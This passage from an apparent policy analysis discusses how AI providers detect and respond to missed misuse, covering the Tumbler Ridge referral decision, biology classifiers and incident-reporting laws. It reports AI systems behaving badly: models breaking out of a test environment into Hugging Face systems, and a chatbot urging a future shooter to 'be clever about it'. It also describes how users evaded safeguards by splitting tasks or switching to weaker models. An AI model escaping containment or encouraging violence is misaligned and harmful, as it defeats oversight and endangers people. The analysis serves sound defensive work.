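Some automated methods use one detector to help repair another. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) points out that an earlier system of this kind relies on an outside classifier to find gaps in its coverage, so it can't discover attacks that the outside classifier also misses. Two detectors are more useful to each other when they work in different ways. In the tests for *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the errors of a probe (a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal computations) and a text classifier overlapped less than those of two text classifiers. Combining the probe with a text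 classifier caught more attacks than using either alone. Conversations on which such detectors disagree are a good place to look for missed attacks.

Misuse that both detectors miss will stay hidden unless someone checks conversations that neither flagged. *Persona Guardrail* includes a limited version of this check. A stronger model judges each sampled conversation without seeing the guardrail's decision, and then independent reviewers look at the disagreements and some of the agreements. Only the agreements can reveal misuse that both the guardrail and the stronger model missed.

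Random review of unflagged traffic, which a provider needs anyway to estimate its recall, does the same on a larger scale. It finds few cases, perhaps one in 10,000 low-scoring conversations, but those cases aren't biased towards what the classifier already detects. Threat hunters find more cases, but theirs are biased towards the misuse they already suspect. A provider could sensibly train on cases from every source, add generated imitations to make up for small numbers, and reserve some of the randomly found cases for testing. To do that, it has to record how each case was found.

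Anthropic's study of 832 accounts banned for hacking illustrates the risk. Only 54 of the account holders used Claude to move from one compromised machine to others in the same network, but their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic is expanding its classifiers and probes to catch the techniques associated with high scores. That seems a reasonable use of what the company knows, but automated safeguards and investigators had found all these accounts, and the risk score draws partly on the safety classifiers. If some dangerous hackers behave in ways that neither the classifiers nor the investigators noticed, the study doesn't show what to add to catch them.

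### When no single exchange shows the misuse

More examples can't help a classifier if the evidence isn't in its input, but sometimes adding a little more text to that input is enough. Testers found that Anthropic's earlier system, which judged requests and replies separately, missed harm that became clear when someone read the two together. The company's researchers then trained a classifier that judges each reply in the context of the request, and again paid outsiders to attack it. The researchers counted an attack as a serious failure if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

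The old system had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries and the new classifier had two in 226,000, which is less than half the rate. With counts this small, an unimproved system would do this well by luck about one time in five. The new classifier and two later versions that also read request and reply together had a combined eight failures in 993,000 queries, which is stronger evidence of improvement. But the questions and rewards changed between rounds, so the classifiers may not account for all of the difference.

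In other cases, even the full exchange contains too little to reveal misuse. One Iranian user was building malware and fake login pages aimed at people inside Iran. Claude mostly refused the openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards did less well once the user split the work into pieces that each looked like ordinary web development. If the provider labelled those pieces as harmful and retrained the classifier on them, it would start flagging the thousands of honest developers who also need a login page.

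The fake dating apps, where no exchange showed the deception, are a more extreme example. An honest companion service, whose users know they are talking to a machine, could produce exactly the same conversation. No classifier could distinguish the two from the text, however many examples it was trained on, because the difference lay in what the studio told its customers.

Account-level detection addresses this by combining weak signs. Suppose one user in 100,000 is building malware, and a certain kind of request is three times as common among such users as among everyone else. One such request raises the chance that the user is building malware to about 3 in 100,000, which is far too low to act on. Ten independent requests of this kind multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and raise the chance to roughly 37%, which would easily justify having a person review the account.

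The calculation is too optimistic, because the requests aren't independent. A developer who asks for one login page often has legitimate reasons to ask for several. A real system would have to learn which combinations are unusual, such as login pages that imitate several unrelated companies.

Spreading the work over several accounts also weakens the method. If the ten requests came from five accounts, two from each, every account would have a chance of only about 9 in 100,000. The Iranian user worked through free accounts in 16 separate organisations, Anthropic's term for its customer units. The provider therefore has to link accounts before it adds up the signs. When Chinese AI companies use proxy networks to copy Claude, Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one by one. It can also ask holders of suspicious accounts to prove their identity,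 and it bans those who don't.

For the dating apps, the useful evidence was probably the scale of the operation and the way the studio got access. The studio used more than 4,700 invented personas to talk to strangers around the clock, mostly through accounts that belonged to reseller networks. Anthropic says its broader measures against account abuse often disrupt such accounts. These measures don't depend on deciding whether a given flirtatious message is fraudulent. But a dishonest studio that paid for an ordinary account under its own name would look much like an honest one, and the provider would need a user complaint or a look at the app's advertising to tell them apart.

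Account-level detection is more intrusive than scoring one message, and its alerts take longer to review. The provider in the rental case could still start with a simple check, since the decisive clue was the same flat appearing in four cities. A program could compare the addresses in an account's messages and alert a reviewer only when they conflict.

### Attackers learn from detection too

People caught by a better detector may change what they do, and the Russian espionage group behind the hijacked hotel WiFi had automated this. Its AI agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware, and when one did, they modified and rebuilt the malware until nothing detected it. Anthropic concludes that a capable attacker may now, at least in theory, get around detections faster than defenders can write them. The group was adapting to antivirus software, not Claude's classifiers,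 so the case doesn't show that classifiers for AI misuse would fail as quickly. An attacker can test privately against a copy of a security product, but testing against a provider's classifier means sending requests that the provider can see.

A user who is refused immediately can more easily tell which request gave them away than one who is banned days later after slower checks. But slower checks let the user continue in the meantime, which may be acceptable for spam but hardly for weapons work. A provider could block dangerous requests immediately and keep secret the account-level signs it uses to detect misuse.

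Narrow detections are probably the easiest to evade. After banning the person in Bangladesh who produced fake news in fixed batches of 15 headlines, Anthropic expected new accounts to appear and built detections for the operation's "behavioral signatures". If a signature includes the batch size, the operator can evade it by asking for 20 headlines instead. Such signatures can catch a careless user who returns, but they don't replace a classifier that recognises fabricated news.

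Some misusers respond to a stronger safeguard by switching to another model. Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking abilities after Anthropic's safeguards degraded the attempt. Anthropic saw Zhipu employees switch to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another company's leading model, specifically because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. The researcher who planned experiments on bird flu did all the work on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because the classifiers on stronger models blocked it. Anthropic judged that these weaker models gave only limited help, mostly clerical.

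By that account, the biology classifiers did much of what they were meant to do, even though the misuse continued. But a provider that measured misuse only on the protected model would see it fall and might conclude that it had stopped. The provider should check whether the same people are using its other models, and tell other companies what to watch for.

Bengio and colleagues cite some evidence that getting around safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them. If so, the speed of the whole update process matters as much as the quality of the classifier. An update that takes three months to release and works for only two weeks would achieve little for the effort, even if it did very well in tests.

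### What companies reveal about their fixes

After almost every case in its September 2026 report, Anthropic says it used the findings to improve its safeguards. It usually gives no details, but it names some changes. It launched new classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development after investigating weapons projects. It strengthened its classifiers against attempts to copy its models when it released Fable 5, and it later stopped new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation in ways that had helped people extract Claude's reasoning. Guru and colleagues add that Anthropic updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk hackers and is developing signals for attacks in which an AI agent carries out many steps on its own.

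Neither publication reports a measured effect for any of these changes, so readers can't tell whether the weapons classifiers would have caught the rocket builders in Yemen, or how many innocent engineers they now flag. Zhipu's retreat from Fable is the closest thing to evidence from live use, but it involves one determined group whose behaviour Anthropic happened to be watching.

The companies do publish other numbers. Anthropic reported that fallbacks on Fable 5 fell by about 85% after it changed the biology safeguards, but that mainly measures how often users were interrupted. OpenAI's 91.5% refusal rate for hacking jailbreaks comes from running a new model on a test set, so it doesn't show whether a known miss was fixed. Companies have a commercial reason to advertise fewer interruptions and less incentive to admit how much a classifier used to miss.

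A provider could publish a few summary figures without revealing what a new classifier looks for. For the rental case, it might report that the old classifier caught 4% of a set of held-out rental frauds and the new one caught 71% at the same false-alarm rate, and that a replay of 30 days of traffic uncovered 35 more accounts. Six months later, it could add how many new cases had come from banks and other outsiders. Readers could judge from these figures whether the fix had worked, but a fraudster would learn little from them.

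## When should a miss change policy instead of the classifier?

In the rental case, the classifier missed most of the fraudsters' messages that the provider wanted it to flag. But misuse can also get through when a classifier works as its developers intended. It may flag an account that staff then do too little about, or it may pass a kind of request it was never meant to stop. Retraining the classifier won't fix either problem, so someone has to reconsider the policy. The best-known example involves the 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia.

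### What happened at Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for human review. The conversations concerned gun violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. OpenAI had to decide whether the user had broken its rules and whether to tell the police. It banned the account but did not refer it to the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, later explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

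On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, who was 18, shot her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13 at her former school, and died by suicide. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account and shared it with the police. OpenAI's existing system for spotting banned users who come back had not caught her.

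The classifier flagged the future attacker's first account about eight months before the shooting, and reviewers agreed that she had broken the rules, so a higher score would have changed nothing. The failures came afterwards, in the referral rule (or the way OpenAI applied it) and in the detection of ban evasion. Together they were worse than either alone, because a provider can no longer see what a user is planning after banning them. If the provider also tells nobody else, the only safeguard left is noticing when the user returns.

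Much less is known about the second account. O'Leary doesn't say when the attacker opened it, what she discussed there or whether a classifier flagged it. If she talked about violence and nothing flagged it, the detectors failed too. It is also unclear whether OpenAI could have found the account earlier. If OpenAI found it by searching for her name, a search for details from the first account might have found it months earlier, unless the two accounts shared no details.

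The model's replies may have been a further failure. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes the chatbot as advising, "You can still be twisted" and "Just be clever about it." The remedy for such replies would be to retrain the model, whatever OpenAI does about referrals.

### Who decided against a referral?

OpenAI acknowledges the flag, the ban, the lack of a referral and the second account. The dispute is about how it decided not to make a referral. British Columbia sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September 2026. The province alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. According to Bot Mutiny, this allegation comes from whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

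*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports on other suits that blame the company's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane. OpenAI denies those claims. The two versions could both be true, since the decision may have involved several people. Survivors are among the plaintiffs, and Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports 37 claims in total. So far these are allegations, and outsiders have little evidence to test them against. British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

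The right remedy depends on who is telling the truth. If reviewers applied the rule and the account didn't meet it, the rule was too strict and OpenAI was right to loosen it. If reviewers wanted to refer the account and executives stopped them, a looser rule would help little, because executives could overrule the reviewers again. OpenAI would need to change who makes the decision. It could let safety staff make referrals without the approval of anyone responsible for the company's public image, and require anyone who blocks a referral to write down why. Both steps would be fairly easy, so a provider could take them without waiting for a court to establish what happened.

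### A new rule and the old flags

O'Leary's letter, dated 26 February 2026, describes referral criteria that account for users who never discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help assess difficult cases. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under these criteria if it found the account today. She also promises direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds that automated systems use to detect possible violence. The reviews are the least relevant of these changes to what went wrong with the first account, because the automated system had worked there, but they might matter for the second.

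OpenAI had started revising its criteria with outside experts "several months" before the letter, which O'Leary sent 16 days after the shooting, so at least some of the revision probably came before the attack. If the looser criteria were already in force and OpenAI had applied them to accounts it had previously banned, it might have referred this one in time. O'Leary doesn't date each change, so this is uncertain. Any provider that loosens a referral rule should recheck its old flags, because people assessed under the earlier rule may be just as dangerous as those who meet the new one. This review takes fairly little work, since the classifier has already narrowed the search.

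In March 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told Altman that he wanted OpenAI to re-examine all the messages it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer any of them to the national police. Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reports that OpenAI wouldn't comment but that, according to Solomon, Altman had said reassessments were already under way. Solomon also asked experts from the Canadian AI Safety Institute to assess the new protocols.

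Neither OpenAI nor the government appears to have published the result of the re-examination, which is a loss because it would have shown how much the new rule changes. There would be little reason to oppose the rule if it identified only three more accounts in a year of flags, but if it identified 3,000, the police would have trouble following them all up, and many of those users would probably be harmless.

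### What 200 referrals can tell us

OpenAI published its next figures on 30 October 2026, in a post listed on its *Safety* news page as "Community safety report and new protections for teens". It reported making more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. It also promised a Community Safety Report every six months, with the first due in early 2027 and covering the second half of 2026.

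Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison, so readers can't tell whether the looser criteria increased the number of referrals. The company also didn't break the total down by country or type of threat, or give the number of arrests. O'Leary puts ChatGPT's users in the hundreds of millions, so OpenAI probably refers fewer than one user in a million each quarter.

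OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026, or roughly 300 for every violence referral if the pace was steady. A large gap is unsurprising, because American law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material and software can recognise known images, whereas a violence referral depends on a guess about what somebody will do. But the page shows that OpenAI can publish half-yearly counts of sensitive reports, so it could do the same for violence referrals.

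OpenAI wrote that its referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and linked to two news reports, which Rijo describes. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about a farmer in Brazil who allegedly spent two months telling ChatGPT that he meant to kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man left custody on 13 August after 54 days, with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He must have been arrested around 20 June, so OpenAI made this referral before the quarter it was reporting on.

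The Brazilian referral may have saved a child's life, but it may also have put a man in custody for something he would never have done. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the police could not tell from the text whether the chatbot had encouraged him or whether he was answering a prompt in some kind of story. A provider that refers a user should send both sides of the relevant exchanges.

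To learn whether its referral rule works, a provider would have to ask the police what they found after each referral. Some of the people referred will have had a weapon and a plan, some will have needed a doctor, and some will have been joking. The police may not always answer. The provider should also follow up a sample of the accounts it considered referring but didn't, at least by checking the news for those users' names. Otherwise it will learn about its needless referrals but not about the dangerous people it failed to refer, unless one of them becomes notorious.

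OpenAI's October changes also add steps between doing nothing and calling the police. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats (Reuters, *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push*, 2026). Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates a teenager's account over violence.

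Other changes restrict what the model will discuss. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, including details available elsewhere online. The limits apply whatever the user's reason for asking, so they will also hinder historians and journalists. OpenAI evidently decided that it couldn't distinguish a researcher from someone who might imitate an attack well enough to make an exception.

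### The case against telling the police more often

Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* describes an earlier version of OpenAI's rule. Reviewers could report users they judged to be an imminent threat to others, while the model steered users who wrote about harming themselves towards help. After Tumbler Ridge, many people felt that the bar for reporting users had been too high. In his newspaper column *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the Canadian law professor Geist argues that lowering it would be a mistake.

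Geist's main concern is privacy. He expects that holding AI companies responsible for reporting what users write in private would encourage them to monitor people more closely. The same duty would presumably extend to email, text messages and documents stored online. This objection is weaker against a looser referral rule alone, because OpenAI already scans conversations and has staff read the ones it flags. The rule would mainly change who else hears about them. But a company that could be blamed for every unreported threat would have good reason to read more conversations.

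Geist also warns that innocent users could face police investigations, or worse. Such cases could add up quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reviewers see 10,000 accounts a year that a classifier has flagged for talk of violence, and that 20 belong to people who will go on to attack someone.

| | Accounts referred | Future attackers among them | Other people referred | Attackers not referred |
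|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 100 | 8 | 92 | 12 |
| Looser rule | 1,000 | 15 | 985 | 5 |

The looser rule reports seven more attackers to the police, but also 893 more people who weren't going to attack anyone, or about 128 for each extra attacker. Many people would accept that tradeoff if the police responded with a quiet conversation and an offer of help, but far fewer would if they responded with an armed raid or weeks in custody. A provider can't control how the police react, and it may deal with police forces in dozens of countries, some of which treat dissidents as terrorists. It might reasonably set a higher bar for referrals to those forces.

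A low bar for reporting users could also deter people from seeking help. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts might stop mentioning them to a chatbot that could report them, and so never see its suggestion to call a helpline or a doctor. There seems to be no direct evidence on how many users would react this way. The effect on people planning an attack is just as uncertain. Some would keep quiet, and others would move to a model that nobody monitors.

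In hindsight, the old rule looks worse than it may have been. The reviewers in June 2025 presumably saw many accounts whose owners wrote about violence and never hurt anyone. Geist thinks that reporting this account would have been better in retrospect, but that the company should answer for its process and for whether it followed that process. O'Leary also knew the outcome when stating that OpenAI would refer the account today.

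OpenAI could check her statement with the blind test described earlier for incident investigations. It would remove identifying details from the account, mix it with others banned in the same month, and ask reviewers who don't recognise it to apply the new criteria. The new rule is a clear improvement if they refer this account and a handful of others, but if they refer half of the accounts, it is much broader than one case makes it seem. Reviewers might recognise the conversations from publicity about the shooting, which could spoil the test for this account, but the test would still show how many of the others they refer.

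These objections apply more strongly to a much lower threshold, or to a legal duty to report anything suspicious, than to the specific change OpenAI made. Few people planning an attack will tell a chatbot their target, method and timing, so a rule that requires all three will miss most of them. Geist proposes that companies publish their standards for escalating a case and an annual count of their disclosures to the authorities, which would be useful wherever they set the threshold.

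### Biology classifiers that worked as designed

At Tumbler Ridge, the classifier flagged the user, but the response to the flag fell short. In some biology cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report, the classifier let the work through because Anthropic had built it to keep known weapons from novices. Anthropic chose less stringent safeguards for its 2025 models because tests had shown that the models were well below the level needed to help a skilled scientist with dangerous research. It can no longer give that assurance about today's models. The gap opened because the models improved while the classifier stayed the same.

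The classifiers did restrict two of the five projects. They blocked the chikungunya application and kept the bird flu researcher on Anthropic's weakest models. The researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 until Anthropic retired it, then switched to Haiku 4.5. The bird flu project was alarming because the researcher planned to introduce mutations linked to adaptation to mammals and to airborne spread. This kind of flu has killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections but doesn't yet spread efficiently from person to person.

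Anthropic itself estimated that Claude's help was mostly clerical, but the estimate fits what these models could do. The case therefore doesn't show that the rule needs to change, only that the provider has to keep testing its least protected models. Each time it retires an old model, the weakest one still on offer may be more capable than the previous weakest.

The poxvirus application differed in that the applicant used Opus 5, a much stronger model. The group of poxviruses that includes smallpox and mpox has many genes that disable the host's immune defences. The applicant wanted to identify some of these genes and confirm that deleting one weakens the virus. Anthropic's classifiers allowed the request because its stated aim was to weaken the virus. But knowing which gene makes a virus dangerous is just as useful to someone who wants to keep that gene or strengthen its effect. A better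 classifier would probably not have solved this problem, since an honest scientist might have written the same application.

The two toxin projects raise the same difficulty. One researcher built a catalogue of animal venom components, and software to optimise them, to develop painkillers and other medicines. The catalogue also included components that cause paralysis. Another researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to describe some of them vaguely in progress reports. That vagueness might hide a weapons project or be ordinary caution about unpublished work. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists in its biology cases intended harm.

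Anthropic banned both toxin researchers in May 2026 for using Claude from a region where it isn't available. A scientist doing the same work in Boston would not have broken that rule. The bans ended the two projects' use of Claude, at least on those accounts, but didn't settle whether Claude should help anyone with this kind of work. A provider that closes such a case as a regional violation may never decide that question.

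### Trusted access and what it costs scientists

Anthropic concludes that trusted-user programmes, in which the provider checks who users are and where they work before unlocking a capability, are "the only safe way" to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. Anthropic also wants to retain data so it can spot misuse later, and to keep classifiers in place for the most dangerous content.

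This reasoning is sound because, as with the fake dating apps, the provider can't tell honest users from dangerous ones by the text alone and needs other information. Suppose 10,000 honest scientists and ten people who work for weapons programmes want help with the same dual-use research. Blocking the research stops all ten but also shuts out the 10,000. If the provider instead vets applicants, and approves 90% of the honest scientists and 30% of the others, it shuts out 1,000 honest scientists and seven of the ten. That is much better than a total block, as long as the three who get in couldn't cause a catastrophe by themselves.

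These numbers may overestimate how well vetting picks out dangerous applicants. Anthropic mentions Biopreparat, a Soviet programme that employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. They would have had real degrees and laboratories, and could have answered any question about their intentions honestly. The bird flu researcher also worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context. A provider would therefore have to vet the institution and the project as well as the person, which is difficult even for governments with large intelligence services.

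Approved accounts would also be valuable to thieves and resellers. The poxvirus applicant, for example, reached Claude through a reseller. If a laboratory lent out its login or had it stolen, the vetting would be useless, so there is good reason to monitor how people use these accounts. But data retention means scientists must entrust unpublished ideas to a company, which they may not want to do.

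The burden would fall unevenly on legitimate scientists. A large university has a biosafety committee and lawyers to fill in the forms, but a student, a three-person company or a researcher at a little-known institute may wait longer or be turned down. Scientists in regions that Anthropic doesn't serve can't apply at all. Delays could also do harm, for instance if a vaccine team needed access during an outbreak. Anthropic's report gives no figures for how many honest researchers its present safeguards obstruct, so readers can't weigh this burden against the benefit. A provider with a trusted-user programme should publish how many people apply, how many it rejects and how long applicants wait, and let rejected applicants appeal.

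Restrictions at one company also matter less if another offers the same help freely. If Claude would refuse a question, the platform that served the chikungunya researchers sent it to another company's model. Anthropic says its competitors have taken similar steps for their own advanced biology models. That should help, but users can still turn to whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards.

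Five selected cases can't support a claim as strong as "the only safe way", especially when nobody is known to have been harmed in any of them. They do make it hard to believe that a classifier could identify dangerous users from their requests alone. Restricting access seems justified where a single success could kill a very large number of people and the text doesn't reveal who is dangerous. For most toxin research, where the possible harm is smaller and the medical value is high, it would be reasonable to start with lighter measures, such as verifying identity and reviewing the account later.

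### Choosing the remedy

The right fix depends on where the provider's decision went wrong. An investigator can usually find out by asking whether the rules forbade the activity, whether anyone at the provider had noticed it, and whether a careful reader could have recognised it from the text.

| What the investigation finds | Remedy to try first | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The rules, or the classifier's intended scope, did not cover the activity | Decide whether to write a new rule | Redesigned toxins |
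| The rules forbade it and the text gave it away, but the score was low | Fix the classifier | Rental fraud |
| A reviewer understood the danger, but the policy called for too little action | Change the escalation threshold | First Tumbler Ridge account |
| Honest and dangerous users would write the same text, and the harm could be catastrophic | Restrict access | Poxvirus application |

The provider should decide whether to forbid the activity before anyone changes the classifier. Otherwise the engineers who choose the training examples will end up making the policy. A new rule may then need a classifier to enforce it. If the rule can't be enforced from text, the remaining option is to restrict access.

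Some cases need more than one remedy, and some need one that isn't in the table. For the second Tumbler Ridge account, the remedy is better detection of returning users, which neither a looser referral rule nor a new classifier would provide. For the first account, if executives did overrule the safety staff, the remedy is to change who decides. A reviewer who misreads a flag, as in the rental case, needs better information about the account.

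Before adopting any of these changes, the provider should test it on past cases and count everyone it would have affected. For a classifier, this means replaying stored traffic; for a referral rule, reviewing old flags again; and for restricted access, estimating how many current users would fail the vetting. The miss that prompted the change is a poor guide to the change's downsides, because it is the one case where the provider already knows stricter treatment would have been right.

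A single miss can justify a new rule if the harm is grave enough, as it was at Tumbler Ridge. But a rule written after one terrible case tends to fit that case too closely or reach much further than anyone intended. It should have a review date so that it isn't forgotten, as happens with exclusions that security teams add to their detection rules. OpenAI has promised to review its detection thresholds periodically. It could review its referral criteria at the same time, using what the police found when they followed up the referrals.

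## Who outside the company should learn of a miss, and what would make companies tell them?

The provider got its first clue in the rental case from the bank's email. Within a day or so, it knew a lot that the bank didn't, including the wording of messages to about 900 people and the payment card used for four of the six accounts. Others could use that information to stop more fraud, but the new laws on AI probably don't require the provider to share it with anyone.

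### What each recipient can do

Fraudsters who lose their accounts at one AI company can open new ones at another the same afternoon. If the provider passes on the card details and a few sample messages, other companies can search their own services for both. The provider should share them quickly, because the card details become much less useful once the fraudsters get a new card. It should also explain how sure it is that each account is involved. It linked two of the six accounts to the others only through similar instructions, and if either belongs to an honest letting agent, a careless warning could get that agent banned from several chatbots.

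People who have received a scam message but haven't paid need a warning within days. The provider may know only a first name, so the bank or the letting website can often reach them more easily. People who have already paid could use the provider's evidence to claim a refund. A hacked company could learn even more, since the hacker may have asked the model to sort through the stolen files.

The police can find out who holds the payment card, freeze the money and arrest someone, and a provider can't do any of these. They need the original messages and someone at the provider who answers their questions.

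A regulator needs to know which safeguard failed and why more than it needs the fraudsters' names, because it can compare such accounts across companies. If three providers report that their reviewers see only one conversation at a time, the regulator can warn the others. Researchers can check a provider's explanation if they get examples with personal details removed. The public needs the least detail, mainly what the scam looks like and how often the safeguards fail.

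### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the largest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The Act classes these as models with systemic risk, and presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the reporting duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026.

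The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

California's SB 53 covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, defines an incident in almost the same words (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) but sets a shorter reporting deadline (New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026).

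| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breach of fundamental-rights law, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious cybersecurity breach | Mainly harm from a catastrophe, meaning over 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Same as California |
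| Deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger to life or of serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours in the same circumstances |
| Recipient | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, for imminent danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority for imminent danger |
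| Publication | The code requires none | Anonymised yearly summary for the legislature and governor from 2027 | Similar, from 2028 |
| Miss without harm | Only as a pattern connected to a serious incident | No | No |

The European reports are the most useful for learning. A company's first report must give the dates, the harm, the model involved and the chain of events, as far as the company knows them. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. Within 60 days after that, it sends a final report, which must include a root-cause analysis covering any safeguards that failed or that someone bypassed. California asks only for the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. In the rental case, an official who read the California form wouldn't learn that a reviewer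 had closed the one flag.

### Which misses these laws cover

The texts of the laws suggest the following answers for four kinds of miss, if each had happened where the law applies:

| Miss | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Rental fraud that cost 31 people £48,000 | Only if the losses count as serious harm to property | No |
| Criminals direct a model to help them break into several companies | Yes, within five days, if the breach is serious | No |
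| A scientist gets help with a worrying poxvirus application, with no known harm | No | No |
| A user discusses violence with a chatbot and later kills eight people | Yes, within 10 days, if the company has good reason to suspect that the model contributed | No |

The last row resembles Tumbler Ridge, where eight victims died and 27 were injured. Even if every injury was serious, the total is below the American threshold. The harm must also arise in certain ways, chiefly through expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision. Software that guides an ordinary rocket therefore falls outside the first category, and an attack in which a criminal closely directs the model falls outside the second, however much damage it does.

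The 24-hour rule applies only if a critical safety incident has already happened and poses an imminent danger, so a user's threat in a chat wouldn't normally trigger it, even if the user is about to attack someone.

Both American laws require a report in one situation even if no harm has occurred, when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. They have no similar rule for a person who deceives the developer for months to get help with a weapon.

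In the EU, a reasonable suspicion that a model caused harm is enough to require a report, but some harm must have occurred. Providers have to report data on near misses only where these seem connected to a serious incident, so a provider that stopped a hundred similar biology projects just in time could report none of them.

It is also unclear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the reporting criteria among the questions that the code leaves open. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) interprets the Act's definition of a serious incident, but only for a separate group of high-risk AI systems, and it expressly excludes the duty on general-purpose models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into some of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI told the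 AI Office. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act required a report in that case but may not require one in future cases. The same uncertainty applies to misuse by people.

Even the incidents that companies report will mostly stay secret. Neither American state will release the reports under its public-records law. CalMatters (2025) writes that California's legislators and governor will see them instead, perhaps with trade secrets blacked out, but the law allows officials to pass the reports on without requiring it. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that it is also hard to predict what officials will do with a report. Secrecy makes more sense for the details of an attack than for the cause of a failure, which other companies could learn from. An anonymised yearly summary may reach them a year late.

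These rules may change soon. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in November. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements its law will influence AI governance elsewhere. New York's borrowed definition suggests that this is already happening, and such borrowing can quickly copy a gap in one law into another.

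### Voluntary channels

Companies can share much more than the law requires. In 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of advanced models. A warning shared this way could reach other providers faster than a report to a regulator, but the forum doesn't appear to publish how many warnings its members exchange or what they do with them. The tips that Anthropic and OpenAI describe in their own reports are better evidence that sharing works, although the companies chose which successes to report.

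If large companies share information only among themselves, a fraudster they have all banned can still move to a smaller provider or to a model that anyone can download and run. Privacy law may also limit what the companies can tell each other about a customer, and competition authorities might object if rivals jointly decided whom to exclude. Sharing technical clues and letting each company decide for itself whom to exclude reduces both legal problems.

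Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, promising shared alerts about serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but Google and Meta did not. According to The Next Web, it sets no deadlines. It is too recent to judge by results, and until there is an agreed definition of a serious incident, no one can tell whether a company has broken its promise.

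Public databases serve researchers and journalists better than investigators. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, relies largely on news stories, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also collects incidents from the news. These databases preserve cases that people would otherwise forget, and a provider can check them to see whether someone else has already had the same problem. But they won't normally include a miss that never reached the press. The number of entries also rises when journalists become more interested in AI or a company publishes a long threat report, so it is a poor measure of how much misuse there is.

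Under the European code, companies should check incident databases, police reports, the press, social media and research papers for serious incidents involving their models. This is sensible, but a company can't find its unreported misses in a database built mainly on published news.

### When outsiders find the flaw

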